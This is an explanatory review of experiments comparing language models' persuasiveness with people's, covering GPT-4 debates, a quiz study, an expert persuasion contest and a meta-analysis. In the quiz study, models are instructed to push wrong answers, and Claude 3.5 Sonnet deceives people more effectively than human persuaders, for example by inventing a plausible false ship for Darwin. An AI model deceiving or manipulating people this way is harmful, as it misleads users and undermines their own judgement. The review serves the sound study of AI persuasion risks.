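# Whether language models persuade and solve practical problems better than people

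## What it means to use knowledge better than a human

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from hundreds of billions of words of writing and, after further training, answers questions and follows instructions. The writing covers medicine, law, history and rhetoric, and there is more of it than any person could read. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by such models, lists this breadth among the reasons they might persuade well. For instance, very few people understand how the greenhouse effect works, but a model can explain it to someone who doubts climate change.

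To persuade someone or solve a practical problem, a person or a language model has to pick out the relevant facts from everything they know and then use them. A lawyer who remembers every precedent, for example, still has to choose the few that bear on the case and build an argument from them. Whether language models can do this as well as people, or better, is still disputed. Persuasion here means deliberately trying to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or deceptive means. Practical problems include tasks such as repairing a program or planning an experiment.

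### Knowing, reasoning and achieving

Suppose someone wants to persuade a neighbour to have her twelve-year-old daughter vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV). It helps to know that the vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial on this problem, gives that figure at the start. A printed leaflet can state it as reliably as a doctor can.

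The persuader begins to reason when the neighbour explains why she hesitates. If she thinks the vaccine is too new, the number of years that doctors have been giving it addresses her worry much better than the cancer figure does. If she cannot get to the clinic on a weekday, neither fact helps and she needs a Saturday appointment. The persuader succeeds when she gets the injection, which takes trust and timing as well as knowledge and reasoning, and a persuader who notices that the first argument has failed.

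Scholars of expertise make similar distinctions. *The Expertise Level*, a 2022 paper on how to describe experts, separates what an expert knows from what an expert does, and its list of twelve skills has separate entries for "recall", "apply", "evaluate" and "act". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, lists memory and reasoning as separate building blocks of thought, and classes problem solving and social cognition as composites that draw on several blocks. It also judges a system by what it accomplishes and leaves open how the system does so. By that standard, a model has used its knowledge well if the daughter gets her vaccination. Some researchers argue that models often have a knowing-doing gap, meaning that they state the right knowledge or reasoning but fail to act on it successfully.

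### Better than which humans?

To interpret a claim that a model is "better than humans", readers need to know who the humans were, how they prepared, what they stood to gain, how long they had and through what medium they worked. Researchers call the comparison group the human baseline, and a weak one, such as a poorly motivated group, makes the model look better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says that people, like models, need the right conditions to show what they can do, including enough time, tools such as internet access, and pay for good performance.

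Published comparisons often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly tests in which a model answers questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

People and models may also persuade through different media. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which the human case for immigration was a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, held text conversations in which they could reply to the participant. Any difference between the two results would partly reflect the difference between having a conversation and watching a video.

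Studies in this field often compare models with people at one of four levels: typical people, selected lay people, working professionals and the best in the field. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited people at all four levels to argue about British policy in text chats. The terms they offered these people show that a human baseline involves much more than the number of participants.

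| Level | Who took part | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 132 online survey workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None |
| Selected lay person | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of live practice |
| Working professional | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
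| Best in the field | 56 debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition | £30 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8.50 more per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of live practice |

Who counts as a top human persuader depends on the field. Competitive debaters train to marshal evidence quickly, which suits an argument about policy, but they would not be the obvious choice to sell a house. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) uses Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics as examples of peak human ability, but no experiment has hired persuaders of that calibre.

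Percentiles look more exact than these labels but need the same care. Burnell and colleagues would rank a system by the share of people it beats in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), an earlier Google DeepMind scheme compares systems only with skilled adults, and calls a system "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The comparison group matters a great deal. Most adults do not write code, so a program that writes better code than 90% of all adults may still be worse than almost every programmer.

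The best baselines for practical work are quite different from those in persuasion research. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, compared them with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. The organisers paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts then tried each task, with equal limits on time and computing power and the same AI coding assistant, and the best human attempt became the score to beat. This is harder to beat than the group average, the usual baseline in persuasion research, and it gets harder as more experts try.

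### How a persuasion experiment works

Most experiments on persuasion by language models follow the same design. Participants, called persuadees, first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assign them to groups. Some talk with a human or machine persuader or, in other experiments, read a single text, called a one-shot message. A control group gets no persuasive message or chats about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers subtract the control group's change from the persuaded group's change.

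*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with British adults, who exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model. In the later contest with human persuaders, the people being persuaded did not learn whether a person or a machine was writing to them. The organisers also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from pasting in text from a chatbot.

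Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and mood before anyone argues with them. The control group shows how much answers change for reasons other than the arguments. People often give a slightly different number when they answer the same question twice, and some may agree more with any statement after a pleasant chat.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Before the conversation, the treated group's average agreement is 40, and afterwards it is 54. The control group moves from 40 to 41. The effect is

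(54 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 14 − 1 = 13 percentage points.

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that one person in five moved by 65 and the others not at all. It does not mean that 13 people in every hundred changed sides.

Studies use different scales, some with five or seven steps instead of a hundred, so researchers often convert the result into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If it is 26 points in the invented study, the effect is 13 ÷ 26 = 0.5 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, calls these thresholds arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

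Even that comparison can mislead, because researchers do not all divide by the same number. Sehgal and colleagues divided by the spread that remained after adjusting for each parent's starting point, which is usually narrower than the raw spread. If the adjusted spread were 20 points in the invented study, the same 13-point shift would come out as 0.65.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. Suppose the 95% interval around the 13 points runs from 10 to 16. Effects in that range fit the data reasonably well, and an effect of zero fits badly. If the interval ran from −2 to 28, we would learn very little from the same estimate of 13. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability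 that one particular interval contains it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that confidence intervals depend on assumptions about how people entered the study, stayed in it and answered.

In the vaccine trial, run in March and April 2025, Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents to no message, official health leaflets, or one of two versions of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Compared with no message, the leaflets raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.36 to 0.70), and the more effective chatbot raised it by 0.48 (interval 0.30 to 0.65). Both clearly raised intention, but their intervals nearly coincide, so the trial gives little reason to rank either above the other. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the study's senior author,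 Sharath Chandra Guntuku, told Penn Engineering in June 2026. Such a comparison shows whether a chatbot works at all, but not whether it works better than the alternatives.

The intervals may also not capture bias from missing ratings. In that chatbot group, 39 parents opened the survey but never gave the final rating, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. The researchers estimated the missing ratings from what they knew about those parents. If the parents who gave up were also the most annoyed, the true effect of the chatbot could be smaller.

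### Opinions, intentions and actions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) sorts the outcomes of persuasion studies into attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The neighbour may come to think that vaccination is sensible, which is an attitude. She may say that she will probably book an appointment this year, which is an intention. Keeping the appointment is behaviour. Attitudes are by far the easiest to measure, and ten of the twelve comparisons between models and people that the paper pooled recorded them. Of the other two, one recorded an intention and one recorded behaviour. Two of the ten attitude comparisons asked readers how effective a message seemed, rather than measuring whether it changed their minds.

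Intentions predict actions, but imperfectly. *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* followed 843 people from early 2021. By May, 75.0% of those who had been willing to get vaccinated reported having done so, compared with 13.2% of those who had been hesitant.

To observe actions, researchers must build them into the experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted a petition signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. They treat changing a mind and prompting an act as distinct processes. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and an effect on signatures does not establish an effect on votes or vaccinations.

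### Reasons and manipulation

None of these measures shows how the persuader got the result. Jones and Bergen define rational persuasion as open appeal to reason, evidence and sound argument. They define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, and deception as manipulation that plants false beliefs. Telling the neighbour about the cancer figure is rational persuasion, while falsely telling her that the school will expel unvaccinated girls is deception. Using physical force, or a threat that leaves her no choice, is coercion rather than persuasion.

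Some persuasion is hard to classify. For example, a persuader can steer a listener without lying by mentioning only the favourable facts. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell them apart.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour move. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy", because a shift after a conversation may come from honest arguments, tricks or both. A high score on the 0 to 100 scale is therefore evidence that a model can change people's opinions, but it doesn't show whether those people ended up better informed.

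### The main views

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that the leading models are now more persuasive than people, including experts, in text conversations. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that models and people are about equally persuasive on average, though the result depends on the model, format and subject. Linch accepts that models are more persuasive than professionals in the laboratory, but thinks that outside it their persuasive ability, broadly understood, is between that of the median person and the median professional.

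Some researchers argue that language models contain far more knowledge than they can apply to practical problems. Others argue that models already solve such problems as well as skilled people do, especially when the answers are easy to check, as with proofs or programs that have tests.

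## The case that models out-persuade people, experts included

The case rests mainly on three sets of experiments run between December 2023 and May 2026. Over that time, the models became more capable and their human opponents became better prepared. The first human persuaders were survey workers on flat pay, and the latest include world debating champions.

Earlier results gave little reason to expect models to out-persuade people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* that the first fully autonomous debating system, presented in 2021, performed worse than human experts. In several studies, single messages written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, persuaded readers about as well as messages by crowd workers. But few researchers had compared models with people in live conversation.

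### Short debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared GPT-4's persuasiveness with people's in a study of 900 Americans, recruited and paid through the website Prolific. Each participant debated one proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. The software randomly assigned who argued for and against. Each side had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent also saw six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

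GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six facts. People who debated this informed version had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent by the end than people who debated an uninformed human (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Put another way, when GPT-4 and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

These two figures are the same result. Odds compare the chance of an event with the chance of its opposite. Two evenly matched persuaders have odds of 1 to 1 against each other, and a rise of 81.2% turns those odds into 1.812 to 1. To get a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both:

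1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644, or 64.4%.

Two participants who start with the same opinion may finish with different ones if one debates the informed GPT-4 and the other debates a person. When that happens, the one who debated GPT-4 ends up closer to the opponent's side about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive. The confidence interval converts to a range of about 56% to 72%.

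The 64.4% figure covers only pairs "where the two were not equally persuasive", so it leaves out ties. On a scale with only five steps, many pairs will tie. If 40% did, the model would win 39% of all comparisons and the person 21%. The figure also doesn't measure how far anyone moved. In a simpler analysis, the informed GPT-4 shifted people 0.36 of a step further towards its side than human opponents did (interval 0.12 to 0.60). Some readers mistook the 64.4% for the size of the effect. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, for example, carried a news summary that called GPT-4 "64.4% more persuasive than humans", a ratio that the study never calculated.

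The informed GPT-4's lead partly reflects how poorly the human debaters did. On average, people who debated another person agreed less with their opponent afterward than before, perhaps because arguing for a side had strengthened their attachment to it. The same happened to people who debated the uninformed GPT-4. Only the informed version avoided this effect.

It is also unclear whether the personal facts helped. Without them, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% better than a person's, but the interval runs from 16.2% worse to 77.3% better. The article originally reported that the informed GPT-4 also beat the uninformed one, with a P value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) changed this to 0.07. If the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual cut-off of 5%. The informed GPT-4 still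 beat people, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from the facts and how much from its general ability.

Another doubt is that people assigned a side at random may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. The researchers repeated the analysis using only opponents who agreed with the side they had to defend. The informed GPT-4 kept its lead, with odds 122.8% higher, although the small sample made the interval very wide, from 6.2% to 367.3%. The evidence was too weak to establish a lead on the ten topics people felt most strongly about.

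Human opponents who saw the same six facts gained no clear advantage from them. Robert West, one of the researchers, thought this was to be expected, although the size of GPT-4's lead surprised him. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, an article from his Swiss university, EPFL, he argues that models have learned which ways of arguing tend to work from millions of online discussions and from books and papers on the psychology of persuasion. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it does show that GPT-4 did not need long arguments. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

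### A quiz with prizes for persuading

Participants in those debates earned about $3.15 whether they convinced anyone or not. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a reason to try harder. (Some researchers cite this work as Schoenegger and colleagues, after another of its lead authors.)

In February 2025, researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz. 180 of them worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every question had two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia. Others set a true answer against an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or the non-existent *The Ballet of the Swan*. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether petrol in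 California would be cheaper two weeks later.

For each question, the software privately assigned the persuader to push either the right answer or the wrong one. For forecasts, the answer that matched the recent trend counted as right. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and that the advice might be unhelpful. The 50 most persuasive people won £10 on top of a £5 fee. The most accurate quiz takers won the same amount, so quiz takers had a reason to resist bad advice.

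A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with 559 new participants, of whom 374 chatted with the model and 185 worked alone. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment rather than recruiting new ones, and used only the trivia and invented-answer questions that both quizzes shared. This comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

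The table shows what the researchers call compliance, which is the share of answers that matched the one the persuader was pushing.

| Model and task | Compliance with the model | Compliance with people | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushing the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushing the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
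| DeepSeek v3, all shared questions | 62.6% | 59.3% | 3.2 (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek v3, pushing the right answer | 91.9% | 89.8% | 2.1 (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek v3, pushing the wrong answer | 34.7% | 28.2% | 6.5 |

Compliance makes honest persuaders look more influential than they are, because a quiz taker who already knows the right answer counts as complying. Accuracy is more informative because it can be compared with that of people who worked alone, who got 70.2% of the answers right. Honest advice raised accuracy to 78.0% when it came from a person and 82.4% when it came from Claude. Deceptive advice lowered it to 62.4% when it came from a person and 55.1% when it came from Claude. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, almost twice the 7.8-point drop from human deception. In the second experiment, people working alone scored 75.3%. Honest advice from DeepSeek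 raised this to 83.6%, and deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%.

One quiz question was whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*. A human persuader, told to mislead, replied that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude wrote that the ship was HMS *Endeavour*, and that people confuse the two because Darwin wrote about beagles. Both stories are false, but Claude named a real exploration ship and gave a reason why the quiz taker might remember the wrong one.

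The human persuaders had only a modest incentive, since about one in seven could expect a bonus. They wrote an average of just 14 words per question, against Claude's 70. When the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people could answer unaided, Claude's lead in persuading people of right answers shrank to 2.7 points, which could be chance. Its lead in persuading people of wrong answers remained, at 9.7 points.

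Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Its overall lead began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of its false answers, they complied with Claude an average of 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human's false answer had no such effect. An experiment with a single short conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive a deceptive model would be over repeated interactions.

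When the researchers asked quiz takers at the end what they had been talking to, 91% of those who had chatted with Claude correctly said an AI, so Claude's advantage did not come from being mistaken for a person.

### Tournament winners, debating champions and canvassers

Salvi and colleagues had suggested repeating their experiment with experts, such as competitive debaters and political campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a large scale in their contest over British policy (the first section describes its pay and preparation). They released the results in June 2026 and revised the paper that November. Study 1 compared models with random lay people, selected lay people and elite debaters, and Study 3 compared them with professional canvassers.

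The researchers found the selected lay people through a knockout tournament, an idea borrowed from forecasting, where tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who consistently beat their peers. Over three weeks and four rounds, the 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 people they tried to persuade. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each entrant had been and advanced the best. Entrants learned only whether they had advanced, so they gained practice but no detailed feedback. The researchers invited about the top tenth to Study 1.

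The 56 debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. They voted to choose the ten policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and the other persuaders had to argue the same positions. The canvassers, all professional fundraisers, had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

For each conversation, debaters and selected lay people earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasive effect as a fraction of the model's, so someone half as persuasive as the model would earn £7.50. Over the whole study, these bonuses came to about £159 per debater.

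The software matched persuadees live, during four-hour windows each day when human persuaders and models were online at the same time. After a persuadee first rated their opinion, the software randomly assigned them to a person, a model or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a nonpolitical topic. The two sides strictly alternated turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Each opinion rating was the average of three answers.

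The researchers also instructed the models to focus on giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. They used six models across the studies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The results therefore compare well-prepared people with well-prompted models, and are weaker evidence of how persuasive a chatbot is without such instructions.

| Human persuaders | Conversations | Effect compared with control (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
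|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 1,108 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected lay people | 993 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The models moved opinions by almost 13 points on average, and all four of their leads are well above zero. Elite debaters had a little under two thirds of that effect. On this task, the debaters were closer to random lay people, whom they beat by 3.6 points, than to the models, which beat them by 4.6. These figures pool the models' results from three studies. Compared only with the models in Study 1, the debaters were 6.0 points behind.

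Selection and training did make people more persuasive, which suggests that the task measures a real skill. More surprisingly, the canvassers, for all their experience, did no better than the winners of an amateur tournament. Perhaps much of what they have learned depends on being face to face with someone and helps little at a keyboard. Or perhaps they learned little about arguing over policy from years of asking for donations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

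### Looking for a person who could win

Because an average can hide exceptional individuals, the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in Study 1 and in a second study, in which 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9 in those two studies.

Most persuaders held only eight to twenty conversations, so a mediocre one could score well by luck. The statistical model adjusts for this by pulling each person's score towards the group average, which also makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Three of the 318 people then scored significantly above the language models' average on an ordinary test. But if all 318 had been exactly as good as the language models, chance alone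 would have produced about 16 such scores, so these three are poor evidence that anyone was better.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that one more person from any of these groups would have a less than 0.1% chance of beating the models. They fitted a bell curve to the persuaders they had. The estimate applies to another debater or tournament winner, but not to a gifted politician, since none took part.

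The models also led on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues. The researchers divided persuadees in 14 ways, by characteristics such as politics, personality and background, and the models had a statistically clear lead in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups.

The models' lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. Part of the reason is that someone who already rates a position at 90 can rise by only 10 points. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew a lot (5.4 points).

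### How far the result reaches

Jack Clark quickly drew a strong conclusion from the contest. In June 2026 he wrote in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models were the strongest persuaders in the contest. He goes on to specify "text-based persuasion", and this qualification is important because several features of the contest may have favoured the models.

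All the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Outside the laboratory, people also get messages from friends and doctors, which can be unusually effective because the reader already trusts the sender. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the models' lead may not extend to persuaders whom people know. Their data don't show whether it does, but a family doctor with a few facts could plausibly be more persuasive than a model with hundreds.

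The people being persuaded were paid volunteers who had signed up for online surveys, and many took part several times. They may be unusually willing to read long messages from a stranger. The researchers reply that the models were already ahead in participants' first sessions, before participants could get used to the task, and that the results were consistent across subgroups. Both replies help, but neither covers people who would never agree to a 14-minute political chat, because no subgroup includes them. The researchers acknowledge that such people may respond differently.

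Volunteers might also give the answers they think the researchers want. The control group, who chatted about something else, does not rule this out, because only people who had just read an argument for a position could guess what the study was about. However, the researchers note that a small part of the models' effect was still detectable when they contacted participants again months later. A wish to please would probably not last that long.

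Some persuadees dropped out before giving a final rating, and in Study 1 they did so more often after talking with people than with models. If those who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade, their absence would distort the comparison. The researchers recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about the missing answers, and the models stayed ahead. In Study 3, people dropped out at similar rates whoever they talked to.

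The contest also took place entirely in text, so the human persuaders couldn't use voice, facial expression or physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and that skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings suggest that limiting the contest to text hurt the human persuaders less than one might expect. But neither finding comes from a contest between a person and a model, and the researchers still think rapport and standing may matter more in a courtroom or a negotiation.

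The canvassers and lay people were free to argue as they liked, so they did not have to compete with the models on facts, where the models' greater knowledge gave them an advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models were 6.0 points ahead of them.

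The chat software is a more serious concern. It blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch. Someone who persuades by text for a living could paste in prepared answers. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers later held models to human length and speed, coached debaters were as persuasive as the models. The researchers concede that the software may have slowed people down. A good set of prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

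Finally, the experts came from only two occupations. The contest included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that such people may do better. The task was an especially poor fit for negotiators, since the persuader had nothing to offer or concede. The canvassers' results give some reason to doubt that long professional experience would be enough in a text chat, but the canvassers all came from one firm, so their results can't be assumed to hold for every occupation that depends on persuasion.

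The researchers worded their claim more carefully in the second version of the paper. In June they concluded that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans in conversation". In the November revision, they added "in text-based dialogue" to the title and referred to "the expert humans we tested" in the conclusion.

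## The case that models are about as persuasive as people

In the contests described so far, people and models wrote to their audience live. In comparisons that used other formats, such as a single written message or a campaign video, models have often been no more persuasive than people. Hölbling and colleagues pooled both kinds of result in a meta-analysis published in December 2025. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, models were almost exactly as persuasive as people, and the researchers think that which does better depends on the setting.

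An older meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found AI agents as persuasive as people overall. But its agents included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

### Pooling seven studies

The seven studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues first converted each difference in persuasiveness between the model and people into Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for studies with few participants. A positive *g* means the model was more persuasive. Some studies contained two comparisons, so there were 12 values of *g*.

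The researchers then averaged the 12 values, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true gap to vary from study to study. This makes the weights differ less than the sample sizes do, so a comparison with 4,000 people gets more weight than one with 300, but far less than 13 times as much.

The pooled *g* was 0.02 (interval −0.048 to 0.093, P = 0.53). On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 26 points, as in the invented study in the first section, the models would lead by about half a point. The interval would run from about 1 point behind to 2.4 points ahead.

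An average near zero can hide large differences. If models beat people by 5 points in half of all settings and lost by 5 in the other half, the average would be zero, even though the two were never equally persuasive. Researchers check for such differences with a statistic called *I*², which estimates the share of the variation between results that isn't due to chance in who took part. Here it was 76%, so most of the variation probably comes from real differences between the studies. But *I*² doesn't measure how big those differences are, and in large studies even modest ones produce a high figure.

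The studies certainly differ in what they compared.

| Subject | Model | Model's side | Human side | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and gun policy | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | One-shot message | One-shot message | 1,608 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | One-shot message | One-shot message | 1,245 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | One-shot message | One-shot message | 4,116 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | One-shot message | One-shot message | 734 |
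| Debates on social and political issues | GPT-4 | Live chat | Live chat | 600 |
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Live chat | Live chat | 708 |
| Immigration and other policies | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Live chat | Video | 8,411 |

### Single messages from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Seven of the 12 comparisons used one-shot messages, and in five of those the messages came from GPT-3 or its successor, GPT-3.5. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a short message by the model or, in two of the experiments, by a lay person. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

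The model's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and lay people's messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. The model led by 0.3 points on smoking (interval −1.6 to 2.1), and people led by 0.5 points on guns (interval −0.7 to 1.7). These intervals make a lead of more than about two points unlikely in either direction, so the experiments are evidence that these models and lay writers are about equally persuasive.

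Another group read a message that a person had picked from five written by the model. Across the two experiments, this selection added 0.9 points to the model's effect, which could be chance. About 94% of those who read the model's messages on guns assumed that a human had written them. Still, readers rated the writer of a model's message as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writer of a human's message, but also as less unique and less inclined to tell stories.

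Professionals are a harder test for a model than lay writers. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against eight consultants from US political firms. The experiment took place in late 2023 with 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three questions: whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether US elections are rigged, and whether deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4's messages were the same length on average.

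GPT-4 was ahead by 3.0 points when arguing for these statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. But it was clearly ahead only when arguing the conservative side. It led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, by 3.4 when arguing for deportation and by 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the liberal side, all three gaps were 1.5 points or less and could be due to chance. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, but a preregistered one, in which GPT-4 imitated a supporter of the reader's own party, showed the same pattern.

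The most likely explanation is that all eight consultants were Democrats, and people may argue less well for positions they reject. Effort doesn't seem to be the reason, since their conservative messages were about as long as their liberal ones. The liberal side is a fairer test because the consultants were arguing for their own party's positions, and there they and GPT-4 were about even. But three texts per position are a small sample of the profession's work, and consultants often work in teams over weeks. This experiment is not part of the meta-analysis, whose search ended two months before the experiment was published.

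### Chatbots against campaign videos

Nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis come from two experiments by a group at Yale University. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos to find out whether chatbots would be more effective than the methods political campaigns already use.

In December 2024, researchers assigned 5,198 people to one of several groups. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier work. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot shifted people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video shifted them by 0.35. The two effects were still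 about equal five weeks later. It made no difference whether Claude introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which could not answer objections. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage. This time the advertisements were slightly more persuasive, by 0.06 of a step (interval 0.01 to 0.11), although the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side was almost the same.

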